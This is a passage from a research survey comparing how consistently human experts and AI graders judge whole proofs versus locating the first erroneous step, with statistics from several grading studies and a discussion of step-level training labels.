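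The two figures also cover different solutions, because the location figure excludes any solution that either side found no error in. Including them makes little difference. On the same assumption about error rates, the two sides gave the same full label (either "no error" or a step number) to about 62% of the solutions, and kappa is about 0.44.

A better reason for caution is that a physics question has an answer to check. All 83 solutions with a wrong answer contained an error, compared with 24 of the 154 with a right answer. Two people who compared only the final answers with the reference would always agree with each other, and would match the final labels on 213 of the 237 solutions. A problem such as "prove that 6 divides n" has no final answer to compare. The physicists and the AI debate agreed much less often than that, so they presumably did read the working, but a visibly wrong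 answer must still have made many of the verdicts easier.

The closest test on written proofs comes from Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*. They took 300 exercises from university textbooks, 227 of them proofs, and collected solutions from models they had trained. Experts with a doctorate in mathematics or similar qualifications judged 600 of these solutions, and a second expert independently judged 180 of the 600. Each expert saw a reference solution and the numbered steps of the model's solution, but not the model's identity or an automated grader's verdict. Experts who found a substantive error rejected the solution and recorded the first step that contained one. Notation slips and clumsy presentation didn't count.

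The two experts gave the same verdict on 89.4% of the 180 solutions, with a kappa of 0.77. When both rejected a solution, they marked the same step 52.8% of the time, and steps no more than one apart 76.9% of the time.

Fang and colleagues give no chance rate for agreement on the exact step, but the two judgements can be compared without one. Kappa can never be higher than the raw agreement it corrects, so kappa for the step is at most 0.53, which is below the verdict's kappa. It is still lower after allowing for sampling error, because the 95% interval for raw agreement on the step ends at 62% and the interval for the verdict's kappa starts at 0.69. If both experts rejected half of the sample, counting the solutions they both accepted as matches would raise agreement on the location to about 66%, which is still below the verdict's kappa.

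The sample was also harder to grade than average. The team ran an automated grader eight times on each solution and aimed to draw half the sample from solutions on which the runs disagreed, though these made up only about a quarter of the total. Experts would probably agree more often on both questions if the solutions were chosen at random.

In many of the disagreements about the step, the graders chose adjacent steps. Two people marking a ten-step solution at random would match exactly 10% of the time and land within one step of each other 28% of the time. If these solutions had about ten steps each, kappa would be roughly 0.48 for the exact step and 0.68 for the looser standard, so the wider target explains only part of the improvement. A label that is off by one still sends a reader to nearly the right place, and such differences can easily arise when steps are long or a claim is separated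 from its justification.

### Different solutions, different results

Uesato and colleagues report figures that appear to contradict this. Their graders agreed on the first incorrect step 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.915. They agreed on whether a whole solution was correct 87% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.34.

These figures are consistent with the inequality because they come from different sets of solutions. The first describes training data, which the team took from problems its model usually got wrong. The second describes test data, for which the team chose only solutions with the right final answer. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a solution with a wrong answer often has a fairly clear mistake, whereas in a solution with the right answer it can be hard to decide whether a step is wrong at all. Agreement on steps is also higher because the team removed four annotators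 who had often disagreed with the others, then measured agreement on the same solutions it had used to identify them. The team expects the resulting bias to be small, because most annotators either agreed with the others very often or clearly did not.

The kappa for the verdict is also low because most solutions in the test set were sound, which made chance agreement likely. Agreement of 87% with a kappa of 0.34 implies chance agreement of about 80%.

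In the same study, Uesato and colleagues estimated how often each of ten models reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, with two graders per solution. For the model with the most such errors, the rate was 7.9% if both graders had to object and 31.7% if one objection was enough. For the model with the fewest, it was 0.0% and 6.8%, so the two graders never objected to the same solution. Averaged over the ten models, both graders objected to 2.4% of the solutions and at least one objected to 13.6%, so they agreed on less than a fifth of the solutions that either of them faulted.

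This still leaves a difference between the best and worst models, since 7.9% is more than 6.8%, but it makes small differences unreliable. Two of the models had average rates of 3.4% and 3.8% with almost identical ranges, so those rates don't justify ranking one above the other.

In the table, the figures for agreement on the first wrong step from the main study by Yeadon and colleagues and from Fang and colleagues cover only solutions in which both sides found an error.

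| Source | Solutions | Verdict | Exact first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeadon and colleagues, pilot | 18 in physics | 85.9% | 43.4% |
| Yeadon and colleagues, physicists and AI debate | Up to 174 in physics | 79.3% (κ about 0.58) | 51.4% (κ about 0.43) |
| Fang and colleagues | 180 in university mathematics | 89.4% (κ = 0.77) | 52.8% (κ at most 0.53) |
| Uesato and colleagues, training data | Grade-school problems the model usually got wrong | – | 92% (κ = 0.915) |
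| Uesato and colleagues, test data | Grade-school problems answered correctly | 87% (κ = 0.34) | – |

In all three rows of the table that allow a comparison, graders agree more on the verdict than on the first wrong step. Only comparisons within a row use the same graders on the same material. The table does not rank the teams, because agreement also depends on how difficult the solutions are and what share of them are flawed.

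### What voting hides

Zheng and colleagues provide the largest record of experts looking for the first error. They had up to five experts label each solution and kept it once three agreed on the label. The next table shows the share of kept solutions on which the first three experts all agreed, and the share of flawed solutions that needed a fifth expert.

| Problems | First three agreed, sound solutions | First three agreed, flawed solutions | Fifth expert needed, flawed solutions |
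|---|---|---|---|
| Grade school (GSM8K) | 95.9% | 66.7% | 12.1% |
| Competition (MATH) | 91.9% | 59.4% | 16.2% |
| Olympiad (OlympiadBench) | 85.0% | 52.8% | 23.1% |
| Olympiad (Omni-MATH) | 80.1% | 47.8% | 26.6% |

Experts agree much more often about sound solutions than about flawed ones, with a gap of about 30 percentage points at every level of difficulty. Part of the reason is that there is only one way to call a solution sound but several places to put an error. If three experts put the first error at steps 4, 4 and 5, they agree that the solution is wrong, but the table counts this as disagreement. The table therefore doesn't separate disputes about whether an error existed from disputes about where it began. The decline in the second column is more informative. Agreeing that a solution is sound settles both the verdict and the location, and experts do this less often on harder problems.

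These percentages cover only the 3,400 solutions that Zheng and colleagues kept. The first three experts agreed on about 66% of them. If the roughly 30% of solutions that the team discarded are included, the figure falls to about 46%.

To see why discarding has this effect, suppose experts always agree on 60 out of 100 solutions, and on each of the other 40, every expert picks at random among three defensible labels. The first three experts will all agree on about 64 of the 100. The voting rule will then discard about 15 of the contested solutions, leaving 85, and the share with unanimous labels will rise to 76%, even though the experts are no more reliable than before.

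The rule also keeps some disputed solutions in the dataset. If the experts choose between only two labels, at least three of the five must agree, so the team never discards the solution. Suppose experts in general are evenly divided between step 1 and step 4 of the divisibility proof. The published label will be one of those steps, and a different five experts might well have produced the other. The team might discard the proof only if some experts choose a third label, such as step 3 or "no error". For each flawed Omni-MATH solution that needed a fifth expert, two of the five had rejected the label that the dataset now gives as correct.

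The agreed cases can be easier to grade. In Yeadon and colleagues' study, automated graders that hadn't seen the reference answer found the exact first error in 26% of flawed solutions on average, but in 38% of the 19 for which the physicists, the AI debate and the final label all agreed.

### When mathematicians disagree about validity

The verdict's advantage would mean little if mathematicians couldn't agree on what a valid proof is. Some researchers used to assume that mathematicians do agree. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock quote Selden and Selden's 2003 claim that mathematicians show "remarkably uniform agreement" about validity, and point out that Selden and Selden had tested only students.

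Weber (2008) tested mathematicians on the four short arguments that Selden and Selden had given to students. Each argument is meant to prove that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n, the fact behind step 3 of the divisibility proof. The eight mathematicians were unanimous about two of the arguments, while one dissented on a third and two on the fourth. Two of them chosen at random would agree 83% of the time, which is close to the agreement rate in the physics pilot on whether a solution contained an error. The number is very rough because it comes from only eight people and four arguments, but it is lower than one might expect for mathematics this simple.

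Weber also saw how an expert can accept a bad step. When a justification was missing, some of the mathematicians tried examples or used an informal argument instead of working it out. Someone who tested "4 divides n², so 4 divides n" on n = 12 would miss the mistake, but someone who tried n = 6 would find it. Two equally able experts might therefore give different verdicts because they tried different numbers.

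In a much larger test, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether a purported proof in undergraduate calculus was valid (*On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, 2013). The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the proof. A research team's verdicts could therefore depend on which department it recruits graders from, even if all the graders are competent. The study shows that expertise doesn't prevent such disagreements, but it can't show how often they occur because it used only one disputed argument.

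However, Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, found a strong consensus on typical proofs that used standard methods. The 94 mathematicians they asked about five arguments disagreed about a visual one and a computer-assisted one, but considered both atypical and knew that colleagues might judge them differently.

The consensus that Weber and Czocher describe about typical proofs is encouraging, because proofs by language models usually look typical. Dekoninck and colleagues' results are consistent with it: their judges agreed on 90.4% of a set of mostly olympiad-level proofs. But Weber and Czocher's consensus was that the typical proofs were valid, and the experts who read solutions for Zheng and colleagues also agreed most readily about sound work. Graders of AI proofs see many arguments that use standard methods and may be wrong, and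 the calculus study suggests that experts can be badly divided about those.

A verdict can also depend on who the reader thinks wrote the proof. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* describes a study in which nine mathematicians evaluated six arguments attributed either to fellow mathematicians or to undergraduates. Their evaluations of identical arguments changed with the supposed author. This can be reasonable, because a reader may trust a specialist to know why a skipped step works and suspect that a student doesn't. Two graders may therefore disagree about an AI proof because one reads it as a colleague's work and the other as a student's.

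### Repeatable and right

Agreement measures whether a judgement is repeatable, not whether it is right. Two graders who know that 6 divides n might skim the divisibility proof and pass it. They would agree on the verdict and the location, and be wrong about both. If one grader marked step 1 and another marked step 4, they would disagree on the location, although each had noticed a real problem.

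Graders who share materials can agree because they make the same mistake. Yeadon and colleagues examined 99 questions from the physics collection they used and found 16 whose official answer was wrong or physically impossible. They corrected the answers to the questions they kept, but graders who trusted the originals would have made the same errors. They also warn that knowing the right answer may have made subtle errors easier to miss in solutions that reached it. Reference proofs could have the same effect in mathematics, where graders may check an argument less carefully if it resembles the reference.

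Other people can test a claim about where a proof fails, an advantage that no agreement statistic captures. If a grader says that step 4 fails, a sceptic can try n = 6 and settle the matter in a few seconds. A grader who says only "incorrect" gives a sceptic nothing to test, and one who says "correct" is vouching for every step at once. Someone who has found a mistake can point to it, while someone who accepts a proof can say only that they found none. This may be why the mathematicians who rejected the calculus proof in the study by Inglis and colleagues were more confident than those who accepted it. Their confidence doesn't prove they were right, and some of them may have been objecting to a gap that others would fill.

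Graders disagree more about where the first error is than about whether the whole proof is correct, but they have a better way to resolve disagreements about location, at least when the dispute is about mathematics. If graders agree on 90% of verdicts, they still have to say which step they object to before anyone can decide who is right about the other 10%.

### What a direct test on olympiad proofs would need

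The best comparisons so far use physics derivations and textbook exercises. Olympiad proofs are different because they often depend on one difficult idea and their markers share a strong tradition of what counts as a complete solution. To find out which judgement is more repeatable for Olympiad proofs, the same graders would need to read the same proofs and record a verdict, a first error and a mark for each.

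In a test of agreement, the graders would have to work separately and submit their judgements before any discussion. Ma and colleagues began this way. Two experts independently marked 108 solutions to 36 problems, then discussed their differences and refined the procedure. In the main marking, the experts could consult an AI model's judgement. That is a sensible way to produce good marks, but two graders who read the same AI judgement may agree because of it. The test should withhold the AI judgement and tell every grader the same thing about who wrote the proof.

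The rule for marking the first error needs to separate mistakes that matter from those that don't. *AdvancedMathBench* records both kinds because models often make a minor slip before the mistake that ruins the proof. One of its examples is an attempted proof that, among all closed curves around a given area, the circle is the shortest. Step 5 mixes up two sign conventions, which is easy to fix. The fatal mistake is in step 9, which shows that only a circle could be the shortest curve and concludes that it is, without proving that a shortest curve exists. If graders could report only one step number, one might answer 5 and another 9 even though they understood the proof in the same way.

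The team should also publish both the disputed and the settled cases, and report agreement before removing any. A third expert could then examine the disputes without knowing which grader made which judgement, and decide whether each was about mathematics or convention. Fang and colleagues used a third expert when graders disagreed about the verdict, but not when both rejected a solution at different steps. Those cases matter most for judging whether the marked location of an error is right.

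Finally, the test would have to be large. With 100 jointly rejected proofs, the margin of error for agreement on the step is about 10 percentage points either way. Reducing it to 5 points would take 400 such proofs. If graders jointly rejected half of what they read, the test would need 800 proofs with two readers each. The reading alone would take 2,400 hours at the 90 minutes per response that Pandit and colleagues' annotators averaged. Graders who could stop at the first fatal error would spend less time on the flawed proofs, but they would still have to read the sound ones to the end.

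## Whether automated graders do better by step or on the whole

Expert reading is slow and expensive, so researchers also use models to grade proofs. Like human experts, these graders are better at telling that a proof is flawed than at finding where it first goes wrong. Having them check each step usually improves their results, but much of the improvement comes from rejecting fewer sound proofs rather than from finding more errors.

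### Three ways to ask

A researcher can ask a model to judge the whole proof and return a verdict or a mark. She can instead ask for the number of the first incorrect step, or "none". She can also ask for a label on every step and use the labels to work out both the verdict and the location of the first error. The first error is at the first step labeled "incorrect", and the proof passes only if no step has that label. For the divisibility proof, a model might label steps 1 to 3 correct and steps 4 to 6 incorrect, so the first error is at step 4 and the proof fails.

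Plain accuracy is a poor way to compare the results if most of the proofs are flawed. In Hard2Verify, the collection of 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems, the published rates imply that 42 solutions are sound and 158 are flawed. A grader that rejected everything would be right 79% of the time. *Balanced accuracy* avoids this by giving the two groups equal weight:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of sound solutions accepted + share of flawed solutions caught)

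A grader that rejects everything now scores 50%. If the task is to find the first error, a flawed solution counts as caught only when the grader names the right step. Likewise, binary accuracy counts correct verdicts, while exact accuracy also requires the right location.

Pandit and colleagues treat 50% as the score for random guessing on both tasks, but random guessing would score lower on locating errors. The solutions average about nine steps. A grader that accepted or rejected each solution by coin toss, and picked a step at random whenever it rejected one, would accept half the sound solutions and locate about 6% of the errors, for a balanced accuracy of about 28%.

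### Labelling every step of an olympiad solution

GPT-5 was the best of the 29 graders that Pandit and colleagues tested. Its balanced accuracy was 89.7% on judging whole solutions and 70.6% on locating the first error. When the team asked it to label every step and took the first "incorrect" label as the location, its accuracy on locating the error rose to 76.7%.

The team calculated the 89.7% from the same step labels, without asking GPT-5 for an overall verdict, so the test compares two uses of one set of labels. GPT-5 rejected 148 of the 158 flawed solutions but put the first error at the right step in only 107 of them. The other 41 account for the whole drop from 89.7% to 76.7%. In some of those 41, two steps may have been defensible, since human experts also often choose different steps.

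The published rates also show why labelling every step helps. The table converts them into numbers of solutions for five graders.

| Grader | Sound solutions accepted, of 42: asked for first error | Asked to label every step | First errors located, of 158: asked for first error | Asked to label every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33 | 36 | 99 | 107 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 | 34 | 83 | 81 |
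| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34 | 41 | 41 | 38 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 22 | 38 | 63 | 67 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 37 | 41 | 48 | 32 |

When Gemini labelled every step instead of looking for the first wrong one, its balanced accuracy rose from 52.5% to 66.1%. It located two fewer errors but improved because it stopped rejecting twelve sound solutions. Claude also gained only by accepting more sound work. Asking a model to find the first incorrect step may encourage it to find one, even though the prompt allows it to answer that there is none. But GPT-5-mini located nine more errors and accepted two fewer sound solutions when it labelled every step.

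Whether weaker models benefit depends on the score. Of the 23 models that the team prompted both ways, only four lost balanced accuracy by labelling every step. But eleven lost on a second measure, *balanced F1*. If a is the share of sound solutions accepted and b the share of flawed ones caught,

balanced F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

Balanced F1 is low whenever a grader accepts few sound solutions or locates few errors. When asked for the first error, Llama 3.3 70B accepted 41 of the 42 sound solutions but located only 2 of the 158 errors. Its balanced accuracy was 49.4%, but its balanced F1 was 2.5%, which better describes a grader that accepts almost everything. Weak graders generally failed in this way. Asking such a model for more labels mostly produces more "correct" labels, and Seed-OSS-36B located a third fewer errors as a result.

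Giving the model longer to reason helped more reliably. Raising gpt-oss-120B's reasoning effort from low to high increased its balanced F1 on individual steps from 61.5% to 74.6%. A majority vote over up to 16 quick runs of the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference. Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking a proof is sequential work, so many quick readings can't replace a careful one. Much stronger models have appeared since these tests, so the comparison between methods is now more useful than the scores.

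### Smaller steps and formal checks

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues published results for a newer model, GPT-5.4, on their 350 olympiad-level proofs. Asked directly for the first error, it reached 88.3% binary accuracy and 72.3% exact accuracy. Their system, FaithSieve, used the same model and reached 93.7% and 81.4%.

FaithSieve first splits each step into single moves, recording what the solver may assume and what remains to be proved before and after each one. The model gives every move a suspicion score. The system then examines the earliest suspicious move and up to six moves before it. For each of these, it writes down the claim the move depends on and either checks it as arithmetic or translates it into Lean. A separate check compares the Lean statement with the original claim. If they match closely enough, the system tries to prove or refute the statement. A failed proof search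 counts as inconclusive, since a true statement can be hard to prove. The system then maps the evidence back to the original steps and reports the earliest one with reliable evidence against it.

The published totals show where the improvement came from:

| Outcome on the 350 olympiad proofs | GPT-5.4 asked directly | FaithSieve with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound proof wrongly rejected | 33 | 14 |
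| Flawed proof wrongly accepted | 8 | 8 |
| Flawed proof rejected at the wrong step | 56 | 43 |
| Verdict and location both right | 253 | 285 |

FaithSieve caught no more flawed proofs than the direct grader. Its verdicts were more accurate only because it rejected fewer sound proofs, as with Gemini on Hard2Verify. It also located errors better, misplacing 13 fewer, but a wrong location was still the most common failure. On the 200 university-level proofs, exact accuracy rose from 75.0% to 84.5%, again with fewer false alarms, though FaithSieve accepted six flawed proofs and the direct grader accepted four.

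Wang and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see what each contributes, and repeated them with Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model. Each cell gives binary accuracy, then exact accuracy.

| Version, on the olympiad proofs | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 88.3%, 72.3% | 76.0%, 53.7% |
| Proof split into moves, then judged in one pass | 88.6%, 75.7% | 77.7%, 65.7% |
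| Each move reviewed in ordinary language, no formal checks | 88.0%, 73.4% | 86.0%, 71.1% |
| Formal checks on the original long steps | 72.3%, 60.9% | 77.7%, 62.3% |
| Formal checks with a loose translation test | 86.3%, 70.9% | 86.0%, 70.9% |
| Full system | 93.7%, 81.4% | 89.1%, 74.0% |

The small model got most of its improvement from reviewing one move at a time. This raised its exact accuracy by 17 points without any formal checks, compared with 20 points for the full system. GPT-5.4 gained only one point without the checks, compared with nine for the full system. Presumably GPT-5.4 could already follow a long step and needed evidence from outside its own judgement.

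But formal checks lowered accuracy when they covered too much at once. With these checks on the original steps, GPT-5.4 was 11 points less accurate at locating errors than with the direct question. One possible reason is that a prover can get from the first claim in a long step to the last without using a false claim in between, as it could with the divisibility proof. Checking "4 divides n² implies 4 divides n" separately would expose the error in that proof.

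The translation test matters for a similar reason, since a Lean proof of the wrong statement is not evidence for the original. But when two experts reviewed 135 translations, they judged 20 unfaithful, and the system had accepted 13 of those.

The full system also uses an average of about 125,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem, 137 times as many as the direct question. The direct question is a rather weak baseline, because the team told the model to reply with only "correct" or a step number and, in the university experiment, capped the reply at 64 tokens, which left little room for written reasoning. Taking five votes raised GPT-5.4's exact accuracy on the university proofs only from 75% to 76%, as did using a panel of two critics and an adjudicator.

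To make the comparison fairer, the team gave Qwen3.5-9B about as many tokens as FaithSieve uses, enough for 241 votes per problem. This test used 200 short reasoning exercises, such as arithmetic and tracking shuffled objects, rather than proofs. Exact accuracy was 51% for voting and 61% for FaithSieve. On 90 of the 200 problems, all 241 votes were identical, so more votes could not have corrected any errors there. A more elaborate procedure, in which the model split up the solution and argued for and against each suspected error without using Lean, reached 55.5%.

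### The same model, by step and on the whole

Unlike these tests, *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) directly examines whether a model gives better verdicts by judging a whole solution at once or by judging each step separately. It uses solutions to 204 competition problems, 58 of which asked for a proof. Its by-step method, ParaStepVerifier, makes a separate request to the model for each step. The model sees the whole solution but judges only whether that step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, and the solution fails if any step does.

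They also tried both methods with a list of errors to look for, such as guessing from examples, circular reasoning and misuse of inequalities. The scores below are F1 for detecting flawed solutions. Missed flaws and false alarms both lower F1, but correctly accepting sound work does not raise it.

| Grader | Whole solution | By step | Whole solution, with list | By step, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
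| QwQ-32B | 52.9 | 57.6 | 66.7 | 74.3 |
| o1-mini | 60.8 | 68.6 | 65.2 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.8 | 71.6 | 77.1 | 82.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.9 | 73.7 | 82.8 | 83.4 |

Judging by step did better in seven of the eight comparisons. But for three of the four models, adding the list to the whole-solution prompt helped more than judging by step without the list. For Gemini, the strongest of the four, judging by step helped very little once it had the list. A researcher with a limited budget should therefore try a better description of the errors first, since this needs only one request per solution.

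The measure may also favour by-step judging. Among the 146 problems with a final answer, human graders rejected the reasoning in about 60% of the solutions. A grader that rejected every solution to these problems would score 75, higher than several graders in the table scored on the full set. A method that rejects a solution whenever any step looks wrong tends to reject more often, and this measure favours frequent rejection when most solutions are flawed. Balanced accuracy would have given a better comparison.

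Guo and colleagues report larger gains on solutions with more than nine steps, where Gemini's score rose to 85.7, from 66.7 with the whole-solution prompt that included the list. This is plausible because longer solutions give a grader more to overlook. But three-quarters of the solutions had seven steps or fewer, and the scores for the longest ones match simple fractions such as 6/7 and 8/9, which suggests that very few of those solutions were flawed ones.

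### Judging a step without seeing the rest

A grader that judges steps separately has more chances to report an error where there is none. If it wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps, independently each time, it will reject a sound ten-step proof with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Labelling every step in one reply doesn't remove this risk, but it lets the model reconsider a doubtful step in light of the others.

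Yeadon and colleagues tested an extreme version of step-by-step grading on the 237 physics solutions, showing eight automated graders one step at a time with all later steps hidden. Average balanced accuracy for detecting an error was 61.4%, slightly below the 63.7% for graders that read the whole solution. The share of flawed solutions in which they found the exact first error fell from 26.1% to 19.6%. Most of the false alarms came from the weaker graders. DeepSeek V4 Flash rejected about 82% of the sound solutions, while Fable 5 rejected only about 3%. Because the test both hid context and required repeated decisions, it doesn't show which change lowered the average scores. A later line can clarify an earlier one, though, and there is no reason to hide it when the proof is already finished.

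Another approach is to have the grader fill in the reasoning a proof leaves out. In *Step-Level Elaboration Improves Natural Language Verification of Research-Level Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a model tries to write a detailed justification for each deduction, using theorems only from permitted sources. This guards against plausible statements distracting the grader from a subtle flaw, which can happen when it reads the whole proof at once. The test proofs came from FirstProof, a set of research-level problems. Removing parts of the method suggested that it needed both the written justifications and the restriction on sources to locate subtle errors.

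The method's remaining rejections were mostly what the paper calls "pedantic hyper-rigor", objections to conventions that specialists leave unstated. A model might reject a proof about rings because the author never said that multiplication is commutative, although everyone in that field assumes it. Such an objection is easier to deal with than an invented error, because the author can add a sentence. But it brings back the dispute over how much a proof must spell out, and an automated grader that demands every detail will reject proofs that human experts would accept.

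### What a reference answer changes

Automated graders are often given the correct answer, which makes them look better at checking reasoning than they are. Yeadon and colleagues had the eight graders judge each physics solution without the answer, and again with an answer described as known to be correct. Average balanced accuracy for detecting an error rose from 63.7% to 79.6%. A program that rejected solutions only when the final answer was wrong would have scored 88.8%.

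Among the flawed solutions, graders were much more likely to notice an error with the answer in hand, but many of the additional flags were in the wrong place:

| Grader's response to a flawed solution | Without the answer | With the answer |
|---|---|---|
| No error found | 38.3% | 16.5% |
| Flag before the first error | 14.7% | 11.0% |
| Flag on the first error | 26.1% | 37.9% |
| Flag after the first error | 20.9% | 34.7% |

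The share that graders flagged rose by 22 points, but the share they located exactly rose by only 12, and late flags rose by 14. An error's consequences can be easier to spot than the error itself. The results are consistent with graders detecting that the answer was wrong and working backwards to the first bad step they met, but the experiment doesn't prove that they did this.

Having the correct answer also helped graders only when the solution's own answer was wrong, raising the detection rate by about 30 percentage points. For the 24 solutions that reached the right answer despite an error, the rate fell from about 52% to 44%, which could be chance. These solutions most resemble a flawed proof of a true theorem, because the error doesn't show in the last line.

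To test how strongly graders relied on the answer, Yeadon and colleagues took 82 solutions with wrong answers and told seven graders that each solution's own answer was correct. The graders flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no answer. In 177 cases, a grader had identified the exact first error without seeing an answer. It then accepted the solution in 98 of those cases after seeing the false answer, and in 2 after seeing the true one. Fable 5, the best grader without an answer, flagged 83% of the 82 solutions on its own and 19% with the false answer.

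The reverse test paired 50 sound solutions with false answers that contradicted them. The share of solutions flagged rose by 58 points. In 83% of the new flags, the grader blamed a step in the middle of the working, although every step was sound according to the reference labels. A grader can therefore name a specific step without having found anything wrong with it. Naming a step is useful mainly because somebody else can check it, so it is less useful if nobody does.

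A grader can keep some of the benefit by judging the solution before it sees the answer and then having a chance to revise its judgement. Graders that did this located 41.8% of first errors exactly, the best result of any condition, but they also rejected more sound solutions than graders that had the answer from the start.

### Marks for whole proofs

Reference material is more clearly useful for partial credit, because the grader has to know how much of the problem a proof solves. Ma and colleagues tested this on the 435 marked proofs in ProofBench. When o3 had only the problem and the proof, its marks differed from the experts' by an average of 1.68 points out of 7. Adding a reference solution and a marking scheme reduced the difference to 0.96, and most of the improvement came from the scheme. Without the solution and scheme, o3 gave weak proofs, which the experts had marked 0 to 2, an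 average of 1.7 points too many. It also gave good proofs lower marks than it did with them.

Their best grader, ProofGrader, runs o3 five times with both aids and takes the median mark. This reduced the average gap between its marks and the experts' to 0.93 points, with 77.7% of its marks within one point of theirs. When two experts marked the same proof, their marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

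The team read 50 solutions on which ProofGrader was off by at least two points in two of its five runs. It gave too much credit about as often as too little. It was too generous to proofs that followed the outline of the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods, even when their central claims were false. Sometimes it treated a fatal logical error as a minor gap. It was too harsh when it penalised an early misstep in an otherwise correct proof, deducted points twice for the same flaw or required trivial justifications. A grader that gives too much weight to the first error could also be too harsh on otherwise correct proofs, because it does not check whether the rest of the proof holds despite the error.

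Ma and colleagues tried having a grader list the errors before giving a mark. They asked the model for a verdict and the key errors, then gave it that output for a second pass. The average gap shrank from 1.37 points to 1.25 for o4-mini but grew from 0.96 to 1.07 for o3. A weaker model may need the list to notice errors at all, while a stronger one may already have weighed them, and the list doesn't help it decide how many points to deduct for each.

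Marks are clearly better than verdicts for choosing between attempts. In another test, graders picked the best of 16 proofs by o3 for each of 29 problems. Human experts gave the proofs that ProofGrader chose an average of 4.14 points, compared with 2.48 for those chosen by a grader that gave only verdicts. The best proof for each problem averaged 4.62. A verdict can't rank two proofs that both pass or both fail, and on hard problems even the best attempt may be incomplete.

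Gemini 2.5 Pro had a similar weakness when Mahdavi and colleagues tested it. It reliably flagged incorrect solutions, but its partial marks were poorly calibrated when it graded in a single pass. Workflows that first derived a marking scheme from reference solutions brought its marks closer to those of human graders on both of the team's datasets.

Automated graders seem to be more lenient on university-level proofs. Gonzalez and colleagues compared seven of them with human experts, counting a score of at least 0.9 out of 1 as a pass. The experts passed 67.7% of solutions. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%, including about three-quarters of those the experts had failed. DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the human pass rate, at 72.2%, partly because its mistakes largely cancelled out. For every 100 solutions, it wrongly passed about 13 and wrongly failed about 8. GPT-5.2 Pro, which the team considers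 the strongest grader overall, still passed 38% of the solutions that the experts had failed.

The direction of the bias also depended on the subject. Llama's scores in combinatorics were 0.36 too high on average. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3's and Grok 4's scores were about 0.15 too low, probably because these models deducted marks for skipping routine steps that human experts allow a proof to omit. A correction that works for one field could therefore make marks less accurate in another.

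Switching from the expert marking scheme to the course scheme barely affected GPT-5.2 Pro, whose average difference from the human score was 0.13 with one and 0.14 with the other. This is compatible with Ma and colleagues' finding that schemes help a lot, because both schemes here describe the same problem in detail, whereas o3 marked worst when it had no scheme.

An automated grader can also give nearly the right mark for the wrong reason. In one graph theory problem, a solution ignored the condition that the graph is connected, which the proof needs. The human expert gave it 0.5. GPT-5.2 Pro did not mention the missing condition and gave the solution 0.75, deducting points because the text broke off before the end. The two scores are only one or two levels apart on the team's scale, and the scores alone don't show that the graders found different faults.

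In an algebra problem, the solver had to prove that a certain kind of map leaves every rational number unchanged, but the proof assumed this. The human expert noticed and gave the solution 0.5. All seven automated graders missed the circular reasoning, and several gave full marks. Checking whether each claim was true wouldn't have caught it, because such maps do leave the rational numbers unchanged. A grader has to check what the step relies on to find the fault, and this applies both to judging the step alone and to judging the whole proof.

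## What each kind of label teaches a model

Labels on solutions can train either a grader, often called a *reward model*, which scores new solutions, or the model that writes the solutions. The writing model usually learns by *reinforcement learning*, in which it makes many attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The best evidence that marking the first wrong step helps comes from training graders on problems with final answers. Models that write olympiad proofs now learn mainly from a score for the whole proof.

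### The credit-assignment argument

If a grader says only that a ten-step solution is wrong, the mistake could be in any step. If the grader says that the first error is in step 7, a model in training also learns that steps 1 to 6 were sound. Lightman and colleagues call the task of finding the faulty step *credit assignment*, and they believe step labels did better in their experiments because they make that task easier.

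They also point out that a "wrong" verdict gives little information on a hard problem, where most attempts fail anyway. A label with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information. If nine attempts in ten fail, the verdict "wrong" carries about 0.15 bits. If the first error is equally likely to be in any of ten steps, its location adds about 3.3 bits. This argument holds only if the labels are mostly right, since a mistaken location would carry just as many bits.

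The same problem arises when training the writer. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method in *InT*. The model makes n attempts at a problem, and each attempt gets a reward r, for instance 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The *advantage* of attempt i is its reward minus the average:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + rₙ) / n

Training then makes every step of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If the divisibility proof fails while other attempts succeed, training makes the sound claim that 3 divides n less likely, along with the false claim that 4 does. If every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. On a set of olympiad-level problems, more than 80% of the groups of attempts contained no success at the start of training. Over 60% of first errors came after the fiftieth step, so the failed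 attempts also contained plenty of sound work.

### Early results on grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues made the first thorough comparison in 2022, using a 70-billion-parameter model and grade-school word problems. In the outcome version, the model trained on its own solutions that reached the right answer. In the process version, it learned to imitate solutions written by people. At test time it wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them. The reasoning errors in the table come from solutions whose final answer was right.

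| How the writer learned | How the team chose a solution | Wrong final answers | Reasoning errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| From right final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| From human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| From right final answers | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| From human solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| From human solutions | Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |
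| From the scores of a reward model trained on answers | The same kind of reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

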